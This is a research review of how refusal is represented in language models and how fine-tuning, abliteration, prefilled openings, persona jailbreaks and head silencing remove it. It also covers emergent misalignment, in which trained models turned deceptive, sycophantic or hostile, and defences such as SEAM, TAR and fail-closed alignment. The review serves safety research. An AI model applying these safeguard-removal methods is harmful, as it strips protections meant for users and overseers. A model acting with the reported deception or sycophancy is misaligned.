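| Part of the new training kept | Mathematics accuracy after useful training (%) | Harm score after harmful training (1 to 5) |
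|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 1.55 |
| The part along the candidate directions | 53 | 1.80 |
| The part along an equal number of random directions | 50 | 1.65 |
| All of it | 61 | 2.09 |

The candidate directions preserved 43% of the gain in mathematics and 46% of the increase in harm. Random directions preserved about 20% of each. So the candidate directions had an unusually large effect, but it was about the same for both kinds of learning.

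Filtering didn't separate harmfulness from mathematical ability either. The researchers trained the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the change along the candidate directions. Harmfulness and mathematics scores fell together. Removing these directions lowered mathematics accuracy more than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness by about the same amount. MMLU scores stayed stable in the two models the team checked, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the result.

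The team then looked for any other region that might be specific to safety. They measured how much the main directions of different weight changes overlap, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The strongest overlap was between harmful training and mathematics training. If refusal had its own region, one would expect the strongest overlap to be between safety training and harmful training, because both change refusal, though in opposite ways. The team found no layer where safety and general learning were separate, and the results were similar in a model trained with DPO.

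The separation may be slightly better than the researchers conclude. In Llama-2 7B, keeping the strongest quarter of the directions preserved 36% of the increase in harm, compared with 10% for random directions. For mathematics, the figures were 40% and 30%. The strongest directions therefore had a larger advantage over random ones for harm than for mathematics in this model, though the mathematics figures rest on a difference of one percentage point.

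Post-training also teaches much more than refusal, including how to follow instructions, so the largest changes it makes should help with many tasks. The researchers tried to rule this out by training pretrained models on safe answers alone, but this hardly made the models safe. Harm scores fell only from 4.13 to 3.41 in the smallest Llama and from 4.27 to 3.54 in Llama-2 7B. The results are good evidence against a simple way of protecting refusal during fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that no separate set of refusal weights exists.

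### Shared weights and separable activity

This is compatible with the finding that removing one direction from a model's *activity* can end refusal and leave most other abilities intact, because the same weights can produce two signals that are easy to separate afterwards.

Suppose a neuron receives an input of 1 through a weight of 2, so its activity is 2, and it adds (2, 4) to the residual stream. As in the earlier attention head example, the first coordinate promotes refusal and the second helps with arithmetic, so removing the refusal direction doesn't affect the arithmetic signal. If training instead lowers the neuron's input weight from 2 to 1, the neuron adds (1, 2), and both signals are halved because they depend on the same weight.

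If fine-tuning changes a neuron's input weight to improve an answer about arithmetic, and refusal depends on the same weight, refusal changes too, even if nothing in the training data concerns harm. The weights that produce the refusal direction can serve other functions even if the direction itself is highly selective.

Ponkshe and colleagues also found that mathematics problems and harmful requests activated many of the same dimensions, and that two sets of harmful requests did not always overlap more with each other than with mathematics. But this measure of overlap can easily miss a single important direction. If two kinds of request share 99 of their 100 main dimensions, the overlap is 0.99, even though the remaining dimension may distinguish them perfectly.

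The researchers accept that their results are compatible with selective control of refusal. They distinguish a direction that works in one fixed model from a safety region that stays the same through further training. Experiments that remove the refusal direction are evidence only for the direction. *RefusalGuard* suggests that the direction and the region are connected in practice, because protecting the internal structure of refusal during training on mathematics preserved much more safety than ordinary LoRA did, while mathematics scores remained competitive.

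### Does refusal depend on the first few words?

The third explanation is that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins and leaves the rest largely unchanged. Xiangyu Qi and a partly different team proposed it in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025). *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists it among the main accounts of why fine-tuning damages safety.

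The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(reply) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × …

Suppose a model, before safety training, starts its reply to a harmful request with a helpful opening 90% of the time, and after such an opening gives a harmful answer 90% of the time. The chance of a harmful answer is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If safety training lowers the chance of a helpful opening to 1% and changes nothing else, the chance of a harmful answer falls to 0.9%. Fine-tuning then only has to restore the original rate of helpful openings to bring the chance of a harmful answer back to 81%. Almost any set of ordinary instructions and answers trains a model to open helpfully. This account also explains why supplying the first words of an answer can end refusal.

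Guo's team tested the idea in reverse by making fine-tuned models begin their replies with an apology. They took two versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had been given extra safety training and fine-tuned both on 100 harmless examples. The apology lowered the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version trained on 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version trained on 256.

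The opening therefore matters a great deal, but about a third of the harmful requests still succeeded in the second model despite the apology. The researchers also conclude that the knowledge needed for refusal survived fine-tuning. This doesn't follow from the apology test alone, because a model could have learned from ordinary writing that a refusal usually follows an apology. Their better evidence is that the signal for refusal words inside the model still grew in the middle and late layers after fine-tuning, although the signal for compliance words grew earlier and ended higher.

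Refusal was also easy to restore. After a model had been trained on 100 harmless examples, ten examples of refusals brought the attack success rate back to 0%. The main results don't show whether the repaired models also refused harmless requests more often, and the multiple-choice tests that Guo's team used would not detect this.

A response that opens with a refusal usually goes on to refuse, but other results show that either can happen without the other. When Liu's team silenced fifty neurons in Qwen3-4B, most of the stock refusals disappeared, but the model kept refusing in different words. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuned models still opened with a refusal and then complied.

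### Can fine-tuning reveal a hub?

Fine-tuning could easily disable refusal under any of the four accounts, even if refusal has many redundant parts that make it hard to remove by ablation. Suppose three parts each contribute 4 towards refusal, and the model refuses if the total is at least 3. The model would still refuse if an experimenter removed any two parts. But if fine-tuning reduced each part's contribution to 0.9, the total would be 2.7 and refusal would fail, even though every part was still there.

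After LoRA training on 5,000 harmless examples, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 44.8% of harmful requests but lost only about three points on MMLU. Such a small loss would be surprising if the training had badly damaged an integrator, a part that most abilities need. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered the same model's MMLU score by almost 14 points, but this doesn't show that an integrator was damaged, because training that changes all the weights can damage refusal in one place and knowledge in another.

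Guo and colleagues argue that refusal must be unusually fragile because it collapsed while knowledge declined only moderately. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, accuracy on science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4% after training on 100 harmless examples. But the comparison is uneven, because training on examples that always give helpful answers pushes directly against refusing without teaching a model to get science questions wrong. The choice between refusing and complying may also be close to a threshold, so that a small change reverses many replies. Either effect could make refusal collapse first, even if refusal were spread throughout the network.

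A more informative experiment would start with a fine-tuned model that no longer refuses and restore its original weights one group at a time. If restoring one small group brought refusal back, and restoring random groups of the same size did not, the changes that removed refusal would probably be in that group. Researchers could then disable the same group in the original model and measure refusal, recognition of harm and unrelated abilities, which would help to distinguish the four accounts.

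## Do other safety behaviours share a component with refusal?

Removing refusal leaves scores on general knowledge and mathematics almost unchanged, which is evidence against refusal depending on an integrator that most abilities need. But a model could still have a narrower integrator that refusal, honesty and resistance to flattery all rely on, and that arithmetic does not. Removing it would look the same as removing a specialist for refusal, unless someone also tested the other safety behaviours.

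Researchers have studied this by disrupting other safety behaviours and by removing refusal. Their results suggest that a model's representation of the character it is playing influences many safety behaviours, but that refusal is partly independent of the others.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects, such as suggesting violence as a quick way to make money. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. It differs from the ordinary loss of refusal through fine-tuning because the model gives harmful answers even to harmless questions.

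The rate depends on which questions are asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives Betley's figures as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate because Betley's team had picked the eight questions for their interesting results.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and training on the same flawed code mostly didn't either when it was presented as material for a security course. This suggested that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

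Later studies found the effect less reliable. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in only one of two training runs. In five of the seven affected runs, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before it became misaligned, so stopping early would have avoided most of the misalignment.

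The educational control has not always worked either. When Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that seemingly minor features of the training data could change the outcome. In that study, the models' apparent recovery after very few good examples was largely an effect of response length.

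### Which behaviours change together?

The broadest test so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets, including insecure code and incorrect advice, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. They expressed each change as a share of the largest increase possible:

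shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived in 50% of its answers before training and in 75% afterwards, the shift would be 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. The table shows three of the eight behaviours, averaged over the datasets. The last column is the raw change in how often the model refused.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content | Sycophancy | Refusal (points) |
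|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | 0.438 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | 0.127 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 | 0.223 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 | 0.116 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | 0.005 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 | 0.173 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | 0.011 | +0.9 |
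| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.0 |

Gemma-4 became more deceptive while its other seven scores hardly changed. If all these behaviours depended on one component, damaging it should have changed all of them. This evidence against a shared component isn't conclusive, because some behaviours may take less damage to change than others. Deception was already common before training, at 46% to 70% of answers.

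The small changes in refusal are also hard to interpret. Ministral produced far more dangerous content, yet its refusal rate fell by only 6.3 points. Many of the new harmful answers may have replaced safe answers that the judges did not count as refusals, or refusal may have fallen sharply on the most dangerous requests but only slightly on average.

The models mostly kept their general ability. Average scores on science questions, mathematics and instruction following fell by 6.7 points in Ministral and 5.9 in Gemma-3-4B, and changed by less than two points in the other models. Coherence declined more. In Qwen3-8B, the share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 points.

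The two newest models changed least, but this doesn't show that newer models are resistant. Domingues and colleagues trained these two models with LoRA, which in Qwen3.8 could change the attention weights in only 16 of the 64 layers. No comparable test of the leading closed models of 2026 seems to be public.

### Features for a misaligned persona

Training a model on bad advice about car repairs can make it recommend robbing a bank, which is puzzling because the advice has little to do with crime. One explanation is that a model learns to represent many kinds of character during pretraining, and training on bad advice strengthens an unpleasant one.

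Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested this idea at OpenAI. They used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activity into 2.1 million features, and looked for features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. They adjusted each of 1,000 candidates and kept the ten that changed misalignment most.

The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers limited the strength of these changes so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. This is a weak check on general ability, since a coherent answer can still be wrong.

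The ten features did not all affect the same behaviours. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to involve several overlapping representations, even in a single model.

The same study tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. Before any harmful fine-tuning, this version scored 7% on the misalignment test because it behaved badly in a few narrow areas, but it was not broadly misaligned. After training on incorrect advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Fine-tuning can therefore cause broad misalignment without undoing refusal training. In reinforcement learning experiments with o3-mini, however, versions without safety training became more misaligned than ordinary ones, so safety training may still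 give some protection.

### A shared direction and shared heads

If a persona causes emergent misalignment, models trained on different kinds of bad advice should change in similar ways. Nadaf compared three versions of Qwen2.5-14B, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports. Their activity shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for models altered at random.

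Nadaf also looked for the persona in the original model, before any harmful training. The model processed the same answers twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Since the answers were identical, the difference in the model's activity reflected the description of the speaker. The results largely overlapped across four unrelated topics.

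Removing these dimensions from the residual stream throughout harmful training lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing the same number of random dimensions lowered it only to 27.5%. Adding the persona to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, though at least 98% of its answers were still coherent.

But when Nadaf removed the persona only after training, misalignment fell by just 36%. The model may need the persona more for learning misalignment than for expressing it afterwards. Removing the persona during training also had a large drawback, because the model no longer learned the bad advice in its training data. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character.

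Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components instead of a shared direction. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on the same three kinds of bad advice, then ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model's activity towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings were random and independent, the expected number would be about 0.001.

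The researchers then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers before (%) | Top five heads replaced (%) | Random heads replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports advice | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

Answers did not become less coherent. The result is better evidence for a shared component than a shared direction is, because many components can write to one direction. But the study used only nine test prompts and one base model. All the answers used to find the heads came from the medical copy, which could have made the three rankings look more alike. The experiment also measured misalignment, not refusal, so it doesn't show whether refusal depends on the same heads.

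### The Assistant direction

Developers train chat models to play a particular character, a helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that measures how closely a model is keeping to this character. They recorded the activity of three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters in their default state and while playing 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester:

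v = (mean activity as the default assistant) − (mean activity in other roles)

Some conversations, especially emotional ones and philosophical ones about AI, moved the models away from the assistant end of this direction. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B drifted while talking with a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

The researchers tried to prevent this by setting a minimum value, τ, for activity along the direction:

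x′ = x − v · min(x·v − τ, 0)

If v = (1, 0) and τ = 3, activity of (1, 4) becomes (3, 4), while (5, 4) stays the same because 5 is already above the minimum. Unlike ablation, this does not change the model's activity as long as the model behaves like an assistant.

In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the limit cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona. It did not lower performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In case studies, it also reduced other harmful behaviour, including replies that reinforced a user's delusions.

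In a separate experiment, pushing models towards the assistant end of the assistant direction increased refusals only slightly, and only in some models. The models usually still engaged with the question but steered their answers towards something harmless. Because the assistant direction affects safety mostly without producing refusals, it is unlikely to be the same as the refusal direction.

### What else changes when refusal is removed?

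*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) removed the refusal direction from Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and tested a wide range of other behaviours. The models became more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations unnecessarily, but their reasoning barely changed. Explicit bias and moral judgement worsened severely in Llama but hardly at all in Qwen.

Social behaviours and normative judgement (moral and political questions) also changed the most when the team adjusted the models to reduce bias or factual errors. These behaviours may just be easy to disturb, whatever the intervention, although the earlier result alone looks like damage to a part that several safety behaviours share.

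Removing refusal can affect how a model behaves on tasks where it has nothing to refuse. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared ordinary models from two families with versions whose refusal had been removed, using a decision task in which the ordinary models never refused in 10,800 decisions. Optimism shifted in the same direction in both families, but expressed confidence shifted in opposite directions. A shared safety component doesn't easily explain these changes, since the task contained no harmful requests.

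The results for honesty are also mixed. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) found that removing refusal lowered a model's TruthfulQA score by 7.1 points, while its scores on three general tests changed by at most one point. But the model's summaries became more faithful in one respect, as the share that left out unpleasant details fell from 12.3% to 3.7%.

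Admitting ignorance, another form of honesty, seems to share part of its mechanism with refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* found that adding a direction for either knowledge-based or safety-based refusal generally made models decline more often. But the part specific to each kind shifted the reason they gave, towards lack of knowledge or towards danger. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from safety refusals, models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities.

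### Responses to suicidal thoughts

When someone tells a model about suicidal thoughts, a refusal can be unsafe. The model should withhold harmful information but still respond to the person. Researchers can therefore use these conversations to test whether a safe response depends on the same mechanism as a refusal.

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, computed a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, none of them about suicide or self-harm. They removed this direction from Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B and tested the models on social media posts. The original models had refused to engage with about half of these posts. After the removal, Phi's explicit refusals fell from 20–31% to at most 0.7% across three sets of posts, and Llama almost never refused. Refusal of these posts therefore depends on the general refusal direction.

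In five of six comparisons, more of the replies had at least one problem on a 29-item checklist, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. For one set of posts, the share rose from 44.7% to 71.4% in Phi and from 48.2% to 71.9% in Llama, while removing a random direction made little difference. Part of the rise may be because a reply that engages with someone can contain more kinds of mistake than a short refusal.

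Guidance written by clinicians worked much better, leaving problems in only 2.9% of Phi's replies to these posts. When the researchers restored the part of the refusal signal that the guidance had suppressed, refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but the share of replies with a problem rose only to 3.7%. So responding well must depend on something besides the refusal direction. This agrees with the 50-neuron study, in which requests about suicide seemed to rely on partly separate neurons.

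### Sycophancy and refusal

A model that is eager to please might find it harder to refuse. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested this in three Qwen3.5 models in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*. They trained the models on flattering answers and, in some runs, added a sycophancy feature to their activity during training. Because the feature supplied some of the flattery, the weights had less to learn. Once the feature was removed, the models trained with it were much less sycophantic than models trained normally on the same answers.

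Refusal did not improve as much as sycophancy fell. In the largest model, sycophancy was 53.5 points lower than after normal training, but refusal of harmful requests was only 1.7 points higher. In the smallest model, sycophancy was 43.0 points lower and refusal was 7.1 points lower. Making the models more sycophantic also had little effect on refusal.

Sycophancy and refusal were linked when the user applied pressure, for example by expressing trust or disappointment. Normal training on flattering answers lowered refusal of these requests by 7.8 to 27.7 points. In the largest model, adding the feature during training prevented about 95% of this loss. Sycophancy may therefore affect refusal mainly when the user gives the model a reason to please them. But the text added to apply pressure also urged the model to comply, so the effect may partly come from a greater willingness to follow instructions.

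Sycophancy may not be a single behaviour either. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found separate directions for sycophantic agreement, excessive praise and genuine agreement, and could change each without affecting the others.

Adding a direction for another trait can still weaken refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that pushing models towards sycophancy generally made them answer harmful requests more often. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found the same for a direction that makes answers shorter, which has no obvious connection with safety. Correcting a single dimension there removed most of the harm and preserved the intended effect.

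Suppose, for example, that the first coordinate of the stream promotes refusal and the second makes answers shorter. Adding (−1, 3) shortens the answer but also weakens refusal, while adding (0, 3) only shortens it. If researchers used (−1, 3), the two behaviours would overlap because the direction was imprecise, not because both depend on the same part of the model.

### Does a persona count as an integrator?

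A persona can change a behaviour without using that behaviour's own direction. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that directions for general roles could reduce sycophancy about as well as a direction designed to do so. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which directions for doubting and scrutinising characters achieved 68% to 98% of the reduction from the targeted direction, though they were largely independent of the sycophancy direction. A persona could therefore influence many behaviours that each have their own mechanism.

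This makes a persona the best candidate so far for an integrator of safety behaviours. But other functions *rely on* an integrator, and most of these experiments show only that a persona can influence safety behaviours. Adding a toxic persona can disrupt behaviour that doesn't normally depend on it, as happened when researchers forced a single neuron to an extreme value. Removing the reckless persona during harmful training made Nadaf's model safer, so its safe behaviour can't have needed that persona.

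The assistant direction is a stronger candidate because safe behaviour might depend on it. If it does, pushing a model away from the assistant end should make the model much less safe. Lu and colleagues found that doing so made persona jailbreaks only slightly more successful, but these jailbreaks already worked 65% to 89% of the time, which left limited room for an increase.

It is also unclear whether either persona representation is a hub, because researchers have measured how many behaviours each one affects but not how many components it connects to. A representation with links spread over the modules for refusal, honesty, sycophancy and self-harm would be a connector hub. But all four behaviours could also change if the representation had only one link, to a component that sets the tone of the whole reply.

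Researchers could test this by silencing Haseeb and Tahir's shared heads in an ordinary chat model, checking whether refusal, honesty and resistance to flattery fail together, and recording which later components change.

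## Would spreading refusal across a network protect it?

Developers who publish a model's weights can't stop people from changing them, but they may be able to make refusal harder to remove. One proposal is to give refusal many backups, so that it survives the loss of a few parts. Another is to tie refusal to the model's general ability, so that removing refusal also ruins the model. Refusal would then depend on something like an integrator. So far, backups have worked well against the kinds of damage that researchers simulated in training, but most attempts to tie refusal to ability have failed in independent tests.

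### Independent routes and a shared gate

Suppose a model has three routes from recognizing harm to refusing, and each fails on 10% of jailbreaks, independently of the others. Refusal fails only when all three routes do:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

That is one jailbreak in a thousand. Now suppose all three routes start from the same gate, which also fails 10% of the time. Refusal works only if the gate works and at least one route does, so the failure rate is

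1 − 0.9 × 0.999 ≈ 0.101

The backups add almost nothing, because one failure at the gate is enough.

Networks that withstand random losses can still break up when someone targets their hubs, and an attacker who finds a gate will aim for it. Routes without a common gate may also share another weakness, such as writing to the same direction. Finding many parts that can each trigger refusal therefore doesn't establish redundancy. Researchers also have to remove several of them together and check whether the model still refuses.

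### Training with attention heads switched off

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to create backups among attention heads. They first measured how concentrated refusal was in four chat models. For each of 50 harmful requests, they ranked the heads by how much each one added along the refusal direction, then silenced the highest-ranked heads. Silencing a moderate number of heads greatly increased the share of harmful answers. With 50 of its 1,024 heads silenced, Llama-3-8B wrote detailed answers to requests it had refused before. Srivastava and Panda, who saw almost no effect in a Llama-3 model, may have silenced too few heads.

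Huang's team then trained the models to refuse while switching off each head at random half the time, a method called *head dropout*. If refusal depended on one head, that head would be off in half the training examples, and the model would have to learn another way to refuse. If any of ten heads could trigger refusal, all ten would be off in only about one in a thousand examples (0.5¹⁰). The training therefore favours refusal that many heads can support. For ordinary requests, the researchers left every head on and trained the models to repeat their original answers.

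After this training, the share of harmful answers rose much more slowly as the researchers silenced more heads. They stopped at 200 heads, where replies became very short or incoherent. Before that point, a low share of harmful answers no longer meant that a model was refusing. With 150 heads silenced, the original Qwen model replied to 36% of the requests by saying it didn't understand them.

The slower rise may have another explanation. The ranking identifies heads that write along the refusal direction. If the retrained models refuse partly by other means, the ranking could miss the heads that matter most. Silencing the listed heads would then have little effect, even if refusal still depended on a few others.

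The models became much harder to jailbreak. The table shows the range of harmful answers across four jailbreaks. The last column covers harmless requests that look harmful.

| Model | Harmful answers before (%) | Harmful answers after (%) | MMLU before and after (%) | Harmless requests refused before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 38–100 | 0–0.7 | 46.4, 45.6 | 79.1, 81.1 |
| Llama-3 | 74–100 | 0–1.3 | 65.0, 63.8 | 62.6, 60.2 |
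| Qwen | 81–100 | 0–2 | 54.2, 53.2 | 54.3, 54.2 |
| Qwen2 | 75–100 | 0.7–21 | 69.9, 70.0 | 14.5, 13.3 |

The models lost little usefulness. Across seven tests of ability, the largest drop was 2.5 points, for Llama-2 on science questions. But some of the protection may come from the extra safety training rather than from head dropout, since the paper includes no comparison with models trained on the same examples with every head on.

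Huang and colleagues also don't report testing the retrained models against harmful fine-tuning or removal of the refusal direction. These tests would be important because either attack could defeat many backups at once.

### Backups among refusal directions

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried to solve the problem of a shared direction. They found a direction whose removal stopped a model from refusing, then trained the model to refuse without it. They repeated this for ten rounds, each time removing all the directions found so far:

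x′ = x − QQᵀx

The columns of Q are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and together they span the directions to be removed. The formula removes all of these directions from x, just as x − r(r·x) removes the single direction r.

In Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions after training raised the attack success rate from 0% to only 1%. The researchers also trained a comparison version in which each round removed only the newest direction. Removing that version's ten directions raised the rate to 97%, even though several of them could make the model refuse harmless requests when added. The comparison model had several ways to start a refusal but no adequate backups. Its attack success rate rose steadily as more directions were removed, which suggests that the directions' effects added together and did not all depend on one gate.

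This result has limits. The last round of training removes the same ten directions as the test, so the test is easier than one that removes a new direction computed from the finished model. Also, five of the ten directions were almost inactive on harmful requests. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds may have taught the model to refuse in ways that a single direction can't capture.

Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, the average attack success rate was 1.6%, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% for four other defences. The difference between 1.6% and 2.1% was not statistically significant. One of the four, from *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), randomly removes one fixed refusal direction during training and had an average of 3.3%.

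Different jailbreaks weakened different directions in Llama-3-8B, and none suppressed all of them, which fits the idea that the directions act as backups. Average accuracy on general tests barely changed after the training, falling from 63.4% to 62.9%. But the models became more cautious. Llama-2 answered 72% of harmless requests that looked suspicious before the training and 46% afterward.

A simpler method changes how a model words its refusals. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained three models to give a neutral overview of the topic, then refuse, then explain why. After the researchers removed a refusal direction, these models still refused 91% to 97% of harmful requests, compared with 14% to 21% for the original models after the same removal. This agrees with Labunets's finding that more varied refusals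 spread over more dimensions.

Removing the direction also did more damage in the retrained models. The retrained Llama-2's MMLU score fell from 46.4% to 41.8%, and about 11% of its replies became incoherent. In the original Llama-2, the score fell by less than a percentage point and every reply stayed coherent. Abu Shairah and colleagues infer that refusal had become more entangled with general ability. But they chose the direction that reduced refusal most while keeping at least 70% of replies coherent. If no direction removes refusal cleanly, they may have picked one that damages other abilities, even if refusal doesn't depend on them.

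### Tying refusal to ability

The safety-subspace study found that refusal and general learning already overlap in a model's weights. Yet fine-tuning can remove refusal and spare most other abilities, so overlap alone is not enough to protect refusal. Refusal would be protected only if removing it caused the model to lose other abilities.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, tried to arrange this with a method called SEAM. It relies on gradients, which measure how fast a model's error rises as each weight increases. Training moves the weights the opposite way, to reduce the error. If g_h is the gradient for harmful answers and g_o the gradient for ordinary ones, a small training step of size η on harmful answers changes the error on ordinary tasks by about

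change = −η(g_h · g_o)

SEAM trains the model so that the gradient for harmful training, g_h, and the gradient for ordinary tasks, g_o, point in opposite directions. Suppose g_h = (2, 1), g_o = (−1, −1) and the learning rate η = 0.1. Then g_h · g_o = −3, so one step of harmful training raises the error on ordinary tasks by about 0.3. The same step lowers the error on harmful answers by about 0.5, so the attack still works at first.

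In its developers' own tests, SEAM slightly lowered Llama-2-7B's average score on four ability tests, from 51.6% to 50.8%. After the most intense harmful fine-tuning, the protected model scored below 30%, close to what guessing would achieve on some of the tests. After gentler harmful fine-tuning, the model kept its abilities but still gave few harmful answers.

Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the harm score exceeds 10% and the ability score stays above 30%. None of the attacks in their main comparison succeeded. In a separate test, they trained the defence on some kinds of harmful content and attacked with others. The mildest attack in that test narrowly succeeded, with a harm score of 11.7% and an ability score of 49.7%.

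*CTRAP* (2025) takes a similar approach and trains a model to collapse into nonsense under persistent harmful fine-tuning. In tests on Llama-2-7B, the average harm score after fully harmful training was 10.4 with CTRAP, compared with 29.7 with a defence called Booster.

SEAM only makes one kind of training destructive. It doesn't make refusal and reasoning depend on the same component, so there is no obvious reason for the model to lose its other abilities if someone removes refusal without that training.

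### Independent tests

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested this in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* by removing refusal directions from protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Besides SEAM, they tested TAR, an earlier defence that simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and teaches the model to refuse afterwards.

| Defence | Harmful answers before removal (%) | Harmful answers after (%) | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) |
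|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| SEAM | 2 | 73 | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| TAR | 5 | 26 | 47.4 | 48.4 |

The model protected by SEAM lost most of its refusals but only 1.5 points on MMLU, so it did not self-destruct. The harm figures are worst cases, because they count a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the intervention produced a harmful answer. A single variant chosen in advance produced harmful answers to 58% of requests on the SEAM model but only 6% on the TAR model. The MMLU scores also come from a single variant.

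TAR looks stronger in this table, but its model already scored about 20 points lower on MMLU before any attack. In another experiment in the paper, removing refusal directions from a TAR model led it to give harmful answers to 83% of requests, so its resistance was not consistent either.

SEAM also did little against fine-tuning in these tests. The attack success rate was 73.4% with SEAM and 76.6% without any defence. Kuo and colleagues trained the SEAM models themselves on different data, so they may not have reproduced the defence at its best. But if SEAM works only with the right training data, it would still be hard to rely on.

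A broader test gave similar results. Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to each of three models with 8 billion parameters. One of them, SDD, is meant to degrade a model's answers after harmful fine-tuning, much like SEAM. The researchers counted only attacks that left ability mostly intact, which should have favoured this kind of defence. Yet in two of the models, the average harm score with SDD was within 0.04 of the undefended score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

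They also tested a Llama-3-8B model released by TAR's developers. TAR reduced its worst harm score by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Two other defences lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores below 0.10 and added little safety, since the models still became harmful after attacks.

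Defenders designed several of these methods for weaker attackers. When Hossain and colleagues shortened the attack and made only 2% of the training data harmful, a tuned version of Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's harm score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help a company that lets customers fine-tune its models but limits what they can do, though it offers little protection once the weights are public. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) reports that Zloczower and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning adapted to the defence defeats this whole class of methods.

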